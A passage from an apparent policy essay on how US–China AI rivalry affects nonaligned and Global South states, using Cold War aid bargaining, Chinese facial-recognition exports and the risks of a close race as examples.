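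The Cold War offers some support for this. In July 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan dam, partly because President Gamal Abdel Nasser was dealing with the communist countries. The Soviet Union later lent the money. After the Soviet collapse, aid from rich countries fell from 0.33 per cent of their national income in 1992 to 0.22 per cent in 1997, though tight budgets also contributed. But bargaining was risky. Nasser responded to the American withdrawal by nationalising the Suez Canal, and Britain, France and Israel invaded. In countries such as Angola, the superpowers backed opposing sides in civil wars.

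Proponents can reply that these states would be worse off if China won. Anthropic says that China's technology exports have already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in a 2023 paper that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese facial-recognition technology, particularly in years of unrest. China also punishes countries that defy it. In 2012 it held up Philippine bananas at its ports during a dispute over a reef in the South China Sea.

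If there could be only one AI supplier, many countries would have good reason to prefer the American one. They could lobby Congress, sue in independent courts and read about American abuses in American newspapers. This supports preventing a Chinese monopoly, but the United States could do that without a lead long enough to create a monopoly of its own. American dominance also would not reliably protect people from their own governments. The United States has given Egypt military aid for decades under several authoritarian presidents.

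Bargaining power belongs to governments, and their citizens may not benefit. An Egyptian government with two competing suppliers could ask for better hospitals and cheaper computing, or for better surveillance with less scrutiny of its use. If one supplier attached human rights conditions, the government could turn to a second that didn't, and its opponents might lose options as a result.

These states also share the risks of the competition that gives them leverage. A close race may make developers less careful, and a war over Taiwan would cut everyone's supply of chips. Nonaligned and Global South states would do best with two suppliers that compete for customers and cooperate on safety. The AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing could make that more likely, but no other country takes part, and the two governments could also use it to agree on who may build advanced AI.
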